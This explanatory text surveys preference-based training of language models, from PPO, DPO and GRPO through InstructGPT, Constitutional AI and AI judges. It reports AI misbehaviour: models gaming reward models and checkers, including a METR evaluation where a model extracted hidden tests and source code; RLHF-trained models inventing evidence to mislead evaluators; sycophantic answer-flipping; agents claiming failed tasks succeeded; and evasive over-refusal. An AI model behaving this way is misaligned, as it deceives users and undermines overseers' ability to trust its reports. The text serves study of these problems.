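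With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, a good token whose probability rises from 0.10 to 0.12 has reached the limit, and raising it further doesn't increase the objective for that sample. This clipping keeps each update small, while the KL penalty limits how far the policy drifts over the whole run.

PPO suits a developer who has a reward model and can keep sampling from the policy. Its big advantage is that the scores always apply to the policy's current behavior. It takes considerable compute, because the policy, the reward model, the reference model and the value model all have to run, and *DeepSeekMath* (2024) notes that the value model is typically about as large as the policy. The value model is also hard to train well, because it has to make a prediction at every token while the reward usually arrives only at the last one.

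### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), starts from the formula for the optimum and solves it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

On its own this is no use, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two scores. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ is the same for each and cancels. With $y_w$ for the answer the rater chose and $y_l$ for the one they rejected, putting the policy in training in place of $\pi^*$ gives the loss

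$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

This is the reward model's loss from the previous section, with the policy's own probabilities in place of the score. In the warfarin example, a gap of 1 between the two scores meant 73% of raters would choose answer A. To predict the same split with $\beta$ at 0.2, DPO has to multiply the odds of A against B by 148, which is the factor $e^5$ again.

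Each update makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one, and the update is larger for pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a simpler version without this weighting, the language model could degenerate. They also prove that, under mild assumptions, policies can represent any set of preferences that Bradley–Terry rewards can. In tests of sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO.

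DPO suits someone with a fixed set of comparisons and limited computing power. But the policy produces no new answers during training, so nobody judges the habits it picks up. Christiano and colleagues' Pong player, which played endless rallies, was trained in a similar way.

### Comparing answers within a group

*DeepSeekMath*, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It keeps PPO's sampling and clipping and drops the value model. The algorithm samples a group of answers to the same prompt, scores them, and uses the group's average as the expectation:

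$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the policy gives eight answers to an arithmetic problem and two are right. If right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one of 64 answers is right, its advantage is 7.9. If the answers are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that problem. With GRPO, the policy therefore learns most from problems it solves only some of the time.

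The DeepSeek team trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on about 144,000 mathematics questions, with 64 samples for each. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. It also rose from 84.6% to 88.8% on a Chinese test that the reinforcement learning didn't cover. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using the same method to train the company's general-purpose model, again because it doesn't need an extra network the size of the policy.

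*DeepSeekMath* used a learned reward model, but developers now often combine GRPO with verifiable rewards, which a program computes. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a version in which an answer earns 1 if it is equivalent to the known answer and 0 otherwise. This check takes little enough compute to run on large groups of answers. Some developers also leave out the KL penalty, as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) does when training a model to use tools on mathematics problems. That makes some sense because a rule, unlike a learned score, doesn't become less accurate as answers get stranger. But a rule checks only what someone wrote into it, so a correct number at the end of bad reasoning still earns 1. For a poem or medical advice, there may be no rule to write.

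### InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used the 2020 summarising recipe to build a general assistant, InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They started from three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters.

The researchers hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. A screening test checked, among other things, whether candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers as the researchers did, and how well they answered delicate prompts. Of the 19 labellers who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35. The prompts came mostly from customers trying earlier versions of the model on OpenAI's website, and more than 96% of the data was in English.

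| Stage | Prompts | What the labellers supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | about 13,000 | A written answer |
| Reward model | about 33,000 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| PPO | about 31,000 | Nothing; the reward model did the scoring |

A ranking of four answers contains six comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36. The total is therefore at least roughly 200,000 comparisons before ties are removed, so Lambert's round figure of 100,000 is probably low. Labellers who supplied training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time (±1.5). A separate group, who took no screening test and supplied no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time (±1.3).

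The team used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of every size, because training a 175-billion-parameter one could be unstable. They set $\beta$ at 0.02, which makes the KL penalty very weak. At the optimum, one extra point of reward would multiply an answer's odds by $e^{50}$, so a real run presumably stops long before reaching that point.

Labellers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. When both models had 175 billion, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time (±3), or 71% (±4) when GPT-3 was given a carefully written prompt with examples. A separate group of labellers had similar preferences. On tasks such as summarising, where everything in the answer should come from the supplied text, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information in 21% of cases and GPT-3's in 41%. The training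 also took little computing, at 60 petaflop/s-days for the largest InstructGPT against 3,640 for GPT-3.

The labellers compared how well each model served someone who had typed a request, and GPT-3 did this very poorly. Their preference doesn't show that the small model was more capable, because GPT-3 could do many of the same tasks with more careful prompting. When asked what a list in a piece of code was for, GPT-3 answered in about half of its samples. In the sample that Ouyang and colleagues print, it wrote four multiple-choice options instead.

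PPO lowered scores on reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), commonsense sentence completion (HellaSwag) and French-to-English translation. The team reversed most of these losses by mixing the original text-prediction training back in during PPO, though the model still trailed GPT-3 on DROP, a version of SQuAD and translation. Raising the KL penalty worked less well. Reward dropped significantly, and scores on SQuAD and DROP never fully recovered. The smallest InstructGPT was also slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 of the same size on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, although the larger ones improved.

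The feedback seems to have directly caused InstructGPT to hedge on simple questions. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could accurately predict the result, then listed factors such as the cannonball's size and density. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this happened because they had instructed labellers to reward humility. The model also accepted false premises, offering several theories when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating.

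The team also instructed labellers to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The team said these last two were what they really cared about.

### When the score rises and quality falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied how far a developer can push a policy towards a high score before its answers get worse. Testing this with people would take an enormous number of judgements, so the researchers treated the score of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. They used that model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, kept a tenth for testing, and trained other reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised policies against these imperfect copies and tracked the scores from both the copies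 and the original model.

They optimised in two ways. One was PPO. The other was best-of-$n$, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score from the copy. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the true score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each case. Both curves climb, peak and fall. For best-of-$n$ the peak comes at $d = a/2b$, and at twice that distance the policy is back to where it started. For reinforcement learning the peak comes at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, and the whole gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance.

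Invented constants ($a = 1$, $b = 0.25$) give an idea of the shape. The copy's score here simply rises in a straight line with $d$, which is only roughly what happened:

| Answers drawn ($n$) | Distance $d$ | Copy's score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| 64 | 1.78 | 2.14 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 2.92 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 3.80 | 0.66 |

A developer who could see only the third column would keep optimizing. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n$ = 1,000, and it still fit when they tested it at $n$ = 60,000.

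Ordinary noise can't easily explain the fall. If the copy's score were the true score plus independent random error of equal variance, picking high scorers would improve the true score by half as much as the copy's score, and picking more selectively would always help. The errors must be of a different kind or have a more unusual distribution. A plausible example is the 2020 reward model's bias towards length. Once training has made outputs much longer than usual, extra words may add nothing, but they still raise the score.

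Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the true score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. In these experiments, the KL penalty, which is normally used to prevent over-optimisation, had no benefit over stopping training early. At any given distance from the starting model, the true score was the same with or without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. A larger limitation is that the "true" score itself came from a reward model, so the curves show how one network's score diverges from another's, and the numbers may not hold for human judgements.

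Overoptimization also happens without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. Correcting for length didn't help and may have made things worse. One reason to expect overoptimization is that, with a single judgement per pair, the DPO loss keeps shrinking as long as the gap between the two answers grows, so it never reaches a minimum where training would stop. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues did not identify an explicit law for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data, which is what a developer buying comparisons would most like to know.

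### Sycophancy

A policy can also score well by agreeing with people. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants: Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. All five gave warmer feedback on an argument when the user claimed to like it. When a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, they often accepted the error, even for poems they could attribute correctly if asked. In one exchange, GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer of 2020. The user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and GPT-4 apologised and switched to India. When challenged like this, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions.

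Sharma and colleagues tested whether human feedback was responsible. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data using 23 features, then worked out which features predicted the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors. But no single feature changed the probability that raters preferred an answer by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favored truthfulness.

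They then took 266 misconceptions and compared answers that corrected the user with persuasive answers that agreed. The reward model used for Claude 2 scored the persuasive false answer above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the false answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the false answer higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also became less reliable on the hard cases. They had no internet access and couldn't always tell which answer was right. Flattery doesn't explain their mistakes, because they didn't hold the misconceptions themselves.

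The evidence that reinforcement learning makes sycophancy worse is mixed. As Claude 2 was trained, it gave more biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often. But when the team used the same reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers, some kinds of sycophancy fell. Sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed.

A clearer case came in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was excessively flattering. OpenAI later said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update had done well in standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers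 had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, but it does show that a company can collect approval from real users and still miss the problem.

Researchers also use the word "sycophancy" for several different behaviours. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, count five main ways of measuring it and criticise the research for not checking whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied three proposed varieties across 948 situations. A classifier that saw only the text could tell them apart 57.8% of the time, while the model's internal activity separated them perfectly from the 14th layer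 onwards. Perfect separation is easier than it sounds in a space with thousands of dimensions, so the result is more persuasive alongside their finding that the varieties rely on different parts of the network. If they are right, a remedy for one variety may not affect the others.

To reduce sycophancy, researchers have tried fine-tuning on artificial examples and adjusting a model's internal activity directly. Sharma and colleagues used a simpler method: they put a request for truthful answers in front of each dialogue before the reward model scored it, and the answers it selected were less sycophantic. They also had a model deliberately write sycophantic answers about the hardest misconceptions. When choosing the best of 4,096 answers, the ordinary reward model picked a sycophantic one about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge. *SWAY* (2026) proposes measuring and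 reducing sycophancy with counterfactuals, which are versions of a prompt that differ in one respect.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that a model trained to resist pressure may also resist good reasons. If a patient tells the chatbot that her headache pill contains ibuprofen after all, it should change its answer. Tests should therefore include users who are right to object, because a model that never gives way would pass a test in which every user is wrong.

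### Raters who approve more wrong answers

Sycophancy is fairly easy to spot once someone looks for it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for errors that get past people who are checking for them. They trained small models with PPO on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and in the other, it wrote a program. Both tasks have known correct results, so the team could compare what people approved with what was right.

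For the passages, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question. For the programs, 10 students who knew Python had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Both groups judged answers from before and after the training without knowing which were which.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
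| Passages, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases, but approval went up, so a developer relying on these people would have concluded that the models had improved.

When arguing about the passages, the trained models invented more convincing evidence. One supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and the reader wrote that the "statement and statistics" showed it was correct. Wrong arguments had been easier to catch before training. One, for example, started by defending answer A and ended by defending B. After training, the models' programs were harder to read and often passed all three to five tests that a student wrote, even though they were wrong. In one example, the program written after training passed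 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the one written before. The student accepted it anyway, whereas the earlier program typically failed the first test.

The students spent slightly longer on the new programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't being lazy. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models did get better at the tasks and misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause. The misleading behaviour looks like a real-world case of the deceptive inflation that Lang and colleagues described, and again it requires no intention to deceive. A method that detects deliberately planted misbehaviour almost perfectly did little better than guessing on these models.

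The sizes of these effects may not be typical of today's chatbots, because the models had only about 7 billion parameters and evaluators had just three minutes for a passage of around 5,000 tokens. The programming reward also came from two easy tests rather than a learned model of human judgement. Wen and colleagues chose these tests because their students tended to check programs that way, but the result still reflects weak automatic checks as much as human judgement. Approval and correctness also diverged under the general reward model, however, which the team trained on a widely used set of ordinary users' preferences.

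### Exploiting the checker

Automatic checks leave no rater to persuade, but a policy can still find ways to pass them without doing the task. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, saw this when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

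The cheating made the model's ability very hard to measure. METR estimates a time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that a model completes half the time:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
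| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. A cheating attempt shows that the model could find the exploit, but not whether it could have solved the task honestly.

Verifiable rewards may have contributed to the cheating, because if an exploit earns 1 during training, GRPO makes it more likely, just as it would a real solution. METR doesn't say what caused the cheating, but it thinks the prompts and the wording of the tasks also affect the rate. OpenAI acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks" in its own document on the model, quoted by Buntz (2026) in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

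Penalising cheating in training works only as well as the detection does, because a model can avoid the penalty either by cheating less or by cheating in ways that nobody notices. METR finds it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see, and it credits OpenAI for not training against the model's written reasoning, which would pressure the model to hide its intentions there. METR adds that it might worry more if later models seemed much better behaved, because they may have learned to evade detection, and that checking this would require deep access to a company's internal systems.

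## Having a model judge answers by written principles

The students who checked programs for Wen and colleagues accepted almost half of the wrong ones, even though they could run the code. Experts with more time would probably catch more errors, but they cost more, and some answers are hard even for them to judge. Developers now have language models do much of this judging. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) estimated that a model's labels cost less than a tenth as much as people's. Changing the criteria is also easier with a model, because a developer who decides that answers should be less preachy can rewrite an instruction and run the labelling again, without hiring people to redo thousands of comparisons.

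People still write the principles, choose many of the prompts, supply worked examples of good judging and check the trained model. In the best-known early version of the method, they also made all the judgements of helpfulness.

### Constitutional AI

Anthropic developed that version in 2022. Its previous assistant had learned from human judgements of harm, and it often answered sensitive questions with replies like "I can't answer that", because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wanted a model that would refuse harmful requests and explain why. They also wanted training goals that people could read, since nobody can look through tens of thousands of labels and work out their combined effect. So they wrote 16 short principles about harm, called a constitution. They say they chose these ad hoc, for research purposes.

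The first half of the method produces example answers. The team took a model trained only to be helpful and gave it 182,831 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. Crowdworkers had written 42,496 of these and a model had generated the rest. In one example, the user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the model's draft recommends an app called VeryEasyHack (which doesn't exist). The model then receives an instruction to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its draft. Lightly paraphrased, it continues:

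- Critique: The reply is harmful because breaking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal.
- Revision: Breaking into your neighbour's wifi would invade their privacy, and I strongly advise you not to. You could also get into legal trouble.

The team repeated the critique and revision four times for each prompt, drawing a principle at random each time. The first revision usually removed most of the harm. The team then fine-tuned a base model on the revisions, without the critiques, and mixed in ordinary helpful answers so that the model wouldn't become less useful.

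In the second half, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and a separate feedback model chooses between them. The feedback model receives the conversation, one principle and the answers labelled A and B. Under one principle, it should choose the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The researchers take the probabilities that the feedback model assigns to "A" and "B" as the next token and rescale them to add up to one. For example, 0.45 and 0.15 become 0.75 and 0.25. The reward model learns to predict these rescaled probabilities instead of a rater's choice. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the probabilities in this example correspond to a score gap of log(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1.

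The rest of the training followed ordinary RLHF. A single reward model learned from the 182,831 model-made comparisons about harm and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, and the policy was then trained to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

Bai and colleagues also had the feedback model reason step by step before choosing. This improved its choices, but once it had reasoned its way to an answer, it gave that answer nearly all the probability. A target of 0.99 requires a score gap of 4.6, and policies trained on such targets gave more extreme responses. The team therefore limited every target to between 0.4 and 0.6, which keeps the gap to at most 0.41.

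Crowdworkers judged the resulting models, the largest with 52 billion parameters, significantly more harmless than those trained on human feedback, without much loss of helpfulness. The models were almost never evasive. However, the comparison favoured the new method, because the crowdworkers were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, while the older human labels were collected before the instructions mentioned evasiveness. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the change in instructions. Too much training also caused over-optimisation, with some models scolding users or adding stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies.

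### Human and AI labels head to head

Lee and colleagues, at Google, ran a cleaner test. They trained the same small model, PaLM 2 XS, on human labels and on labels from the much larger PaLM 2 L, and kept the rest of the training nearly the same. People then compared the results with each other and with the model before reinforcement learning:

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
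| AI feedback preferred to the starting model | 71% | 63% |
| Human feedback preferred to the starting model | 73% | 64% |
| AI feedback preferred to human feedback | 50% | 52% |

On a third task, avoiding harm, people rated 88% of answers harmless when the model was trained on AI feedback, 76% when it was trained on human feedback, and 64% before either kind of training. For summaries, combining AI and human labels worked no better than using human labels alone.

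PaLM 2 L agreed with human labels on 78% of summary pairs, which Lee and colleagues compare favourably with the 73–77% agreement among people in the same dataset. But they had kept only pairs where the human rater felt very sure, which are presumably easier, so the model was probably not as good as another person. The final policies are more convincing evidence for AI labels. Reward models trained on AI labels predicted human choices about summaries less well than those trained on human labels (74.2% against 79.3%), yet people liked the resulting policies equally, so predicting raters more accurately doesn't always produce a better policy.

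The judge can also score answers directly while the policy trains, which removes the need for a reward model. Lee and colleagues asked the judge for a score from 1 to 10 and averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it. If the judge gives 7 a probability of 0.5, 8 a probability of 0.3 and 9 a probability of 0.2, the score is 7.7. When both versions used the same small judge, people preferred summaries from this version over summaries from the version with a reward model 60% of the time. One likely reason is that a reward model learns from the policy's early answers and gets out of date as the policy changes.

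Both experiments are old and used models far weaker than today's, but they show that AI feedback could match feedback from ordinary raters on ordinary tasks. For medicine and law, Lee and colleagues recommend treating carefully trained human experts as the gold standard.

### Rubrics and judges that reason

Anthropic still trains its models towards a written constitution, but published research gives more detail about rubrics. These are checklists for scoring answers, and *Rubricon* used them to score answers to health questions. Lambert describes rubrics as a way to extend reinforcement learning to tasks where no program can check the answer.

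Take the warfarin question again. Chatbot A advises against ibuprofen, explains the bleeding risk and refers the user to a pharmacist. Chatbot B also advises against ibuprofen and explains the risk, then lists the warning signs of bleeding and suggests aspirin. Aspirin is dangerous advice here, because it also raises the risk of bleeding. An invented rubric might score them like this:

| Item | Points | A | B |
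|---|---|---|---|
| Advises against ibuprofen | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Explains the bleeding risk | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Refers the user to a pharmacist or doctor | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Names another painkiller | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Lists warning signs of bleeding | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Recommends a drug that raises the bleeding risk | −6 | 0 | −6 |
| Total out of 14 | | 10 | 6 |

Answer A scores 0.71 and B scores 0.43. Without the last item, B would score higher, 12 points to 10, and training would encourage the aspirin advice. The items make the judge's verdict easy to inspect, but someone has to anticipate the dangerous mistake, and the judge has to recognize the aspirin advice as that mistake.

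In Constitutional AI, the principles shape the reward model during training, so changing them requires retraining. Şahinuç, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Scientific Writing Evaluation*, instead trained a 7-billion-parameter judge to read the criteria each time it judges a text. Its prompt contains the text, the scoring rubric and an example for each possible score. The judge writes out its reasoning and then a score. In training, it receives a reward of 1.5 if the score matches the human label, 0.5 if the score is valid but wrong, and less if the answer is in the wrong format. Further training rewards rechecking, with 1 for correcting a wrong score, 0.5 for keeping a right one, and a penalty of 1 for changing a right one to a wrong one. Both before and after this further training, the judge was more accurate at judging how useful peer reviews are than the judges the team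 compared it with. The team also had to penalise very short and very long outputs, partly because early versions exploited the reward.

A judge can be rewarded for the right score even when its reasoning is bad, as in the flawed critiques that Wang and colleagues found. In *ReflectRM*, Qin, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to train the analysis as well. They have a judge analyse the same pair of answers several times. They then take one analysis that led to the labelled verdict and one that didn't, and train the judge to prefer the first. In use, the trained judge writes eight analyses, compares the one it generated most confidently with each of the other seven, and takes a majority vote among those it considers better than that one.

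For a 4-billion-parameter judge, average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 72.7% to 76.4%, compared with 73.5% for ordinary training on verdicts. Part of the gain comes from extra computation during judging, since the judge reached 75.2% without the comparison and vote. The larger problem is that an analysis counts as "better" if it led to the labelled verdict, even if it picked the right answer because that answer was longer. Qin and colleagues argue that comparing analyses reduces the risk of rewarding bad justifications, but they don't have people check the reasons, whereas Wang and colleagues did.

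### How model judges go wrong

A judge's verdict can depend on which answer comes first. Lee and colleagues showed each pair of summaries twice, in both orders, and counted how often the judge chose the same position both times. PaLM 2 L did so for 18% of pairs, the middle-sized PaLM 2 S for 21% and PaLM 2 XS for 56%. In these cases, the large model nearly always favoured the first position and the two smaller ones the second.

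Averaging the judge's scores from both answer orders helps. If the judge gives an answer 0.8 when it appears first and 0.4 when it appears second, the average is 0.6, a mild preference for that answer. If the scores are 0.95 and 0.05, the average is 0.5, which favors neither answer.

A stricter check counts a verdict as correct only if the judge is right with the two answers in both orders. Qin and colleagues tested their 4-billion-parameter judge, before training, on a set of ordinary users' preferences. It was right about 60% of the time in the usual test, but only 35% on a sample of 1,000 pairs where it had to be right in both orders. Tossing a coin each time would give 25%. Their training raised the 35% to 52%. *ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the same check on a harder benchmark. Rewarding a judge for agreeing with its own earlier verdicts raised its score from 50.0%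 to 56.1%.

Length is harder to separate from quality. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, summaries averaged 132 characters before reinforcement learning, 161 after human feedback and 164 after AI feedback. People preferred the AI-trained model's summaries to those of its starting model 71% of the time, but the researchers estimated that this would fall to 59% if both summaries were equally long. The AI labels seem to have encouraged length about as much as the human ones did, although some of the extra length may have been useful. A more direct test of the judge would be to add sentences with no new content to an answer and see whether the verdict changes.

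A confident style can also mislead a judge, especially one assessing an agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools. An agent might cheerfully confirm a booking that failed. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, compared a judge's verdicts on simulated customer-service tasks with the final state of the database, which shows whether the agent did the job. The judge passed 17.3% of failed attempts when using a general rubric and 11.5% when using one developed from attempts whose outcomes were known.

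The paper describes this as a drop of about half, but it is a drop of a third, and three attempts account for all of it. If the two rubrics were equally good, all three differences would favor the same rubric a quarter of the time. So the result is weak evidence that the remedy works, though it does show that judges pass fluent failures. The same model was also both agent and judge. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) lists a model's preference for its own text among the known biases of AI feedback, and that bias could have contributed to the result.

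### Model critics and human reviewers

A model can also help people judge without replacing them. OpenAI tested this on code with CriticGPT, described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). Given a question and a program, CriticGPT quotes parts of the program and comments on possible faults.

OpenAI used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques of code. Contractors took programs written by ChatGPT, inserted subtle bugs and described each one. They tried to choose bugs that an existing critic would miss at least one time in three. Then they compared several critiques of the altered program. Because they knew where at least one bug was, they could tell whether a critique had found it or only sounded thorough.

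The human reviewers were contractors from the pool that supplied ChatGPT's training data. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review, but CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs. Contractors preferred its critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time for inserted bugs and 63% of the time for errors that ChatGPT had made on its own. The 63% figure is a better guide to ordinary use because CriticGPT had trained mostly on inserted bugs, but it covers only errors that a person had already spotted. McAleese and colleagues say that better reviewers surely exist. They think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews and sometimes didn't know the software library involved.

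CriticGPT also invents bugs. A reviewer who believes it may "correct" a working program, or mark down a good answer and so teach the reward model something false. Longer critiques find more real bugs but contain more invented ones and more trivial complaints. OpenAI controlled this by generating several critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

$$\text{reward score} + \lambda \times \text{number of passages criticised}$$

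Suppose a critique with two comments has a reward score of 1.0 and one with five comments has a score of 0.4, and each comment adds $\lambda$ to the total. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the shorter critique scores higher, at 1.2 to 0.9. With $\lambda$ at 0.3, the longer one does, at 1.9 to 1.6. By adjusting $\lambda$, a developer can therefore choose how many false alarms to accept in order to catch more faults.

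Giving the critique to a human reviewer improved this trade-off. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments often deleted some of them and less often added their own. Together, contractor and critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer invented ones. They also wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working without help. This is encouraging for people like Wen and colleagues' students, although OpenAI's contractors were more experienced and had much more time.

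### Agreement and the concept of harm

Because the principle about a wise and friendly person doesn't define harm, it is useful only if the judging model already applies words like "harmful" and "ethical" much as people do. Most of that ability seems to come from earlier training. In the main version of Constitutional AI, the feedback model was a base model given only a few examples of judging. When Lee and colleagues gave PaLM 2 L detailed rating instructions instead of just asking it for the better answer, its agreement with people rose from 76.1% to 77.4% on summaries and fell slightly on helpfulness. Model size mattered far more. On summaries, PaLM 2 XS agreed with people 62.7% of the time and PaLM 2 L 78.0%.

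A high rate of agreement with people doesn't show that the larger model has the concept of harm. The model has to judge answers that nobody has written before, so it can't just be looking up verdicts, as Blockhead does. But it might be relying on signs that usually go with harm, such as insults or a missing warning, and on most pairs, judging by those signs gives the same verdict as judging by actual harm.

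Pairs in which the kinder-sounding answer is the more harmful one are more informative tests. Suppose one answer warmly reassures a patient that ibuprofen is fine with warfarin, and another curtly tells her not to take it. A judge that follows tone will choose the first. That choice wouldn't prove that the judge lacks the concept of harm, because a first-week medical student who understands harm might choose the same answer if she had never heard of the interaction. A fair test would state the interaction in the prompt and see whether the verdict changes.

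Bai and colleagues wrote 217 difficult comparisons to test models as judges, including some where an evasive answer should lose to one that is both harmless and helpful. On these and 221 older comparisons, large models that reasoned before answering did nearly as well as reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. The researchers decided which answers were correct, so the scores still measure agreement with human judgement, but with the judgement of people who had thought carefully about the difficult cases.

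The written critiques are weaker evidence of competence than they seem. Bai and colleagues found that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, even when the revised answers were better. For large models, revisions were about as harmless without a critique, so the stated reasons can't have contributed much to the improvement. People can also judge correctly but explain themselves badly, as speakers do with grammar in Chomsky's account. The quality of a critique therefore doesn't show whether the model has the concept.

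An answer's harmfulness doesn't depend on whether it comes first or second, so order effects count against a judge. The model that chose the same position in both orders 18% of the time still agrees with people fairly well once the two orders are averaged, so its order effects could reflect a limit on performance, like a baby's poor control of its hands, rather than a lack of ability. PaLM 2 XS chose the same position more than half the time and still did poorly after averaging, so there is much less reason to credit it with an underlying ability.

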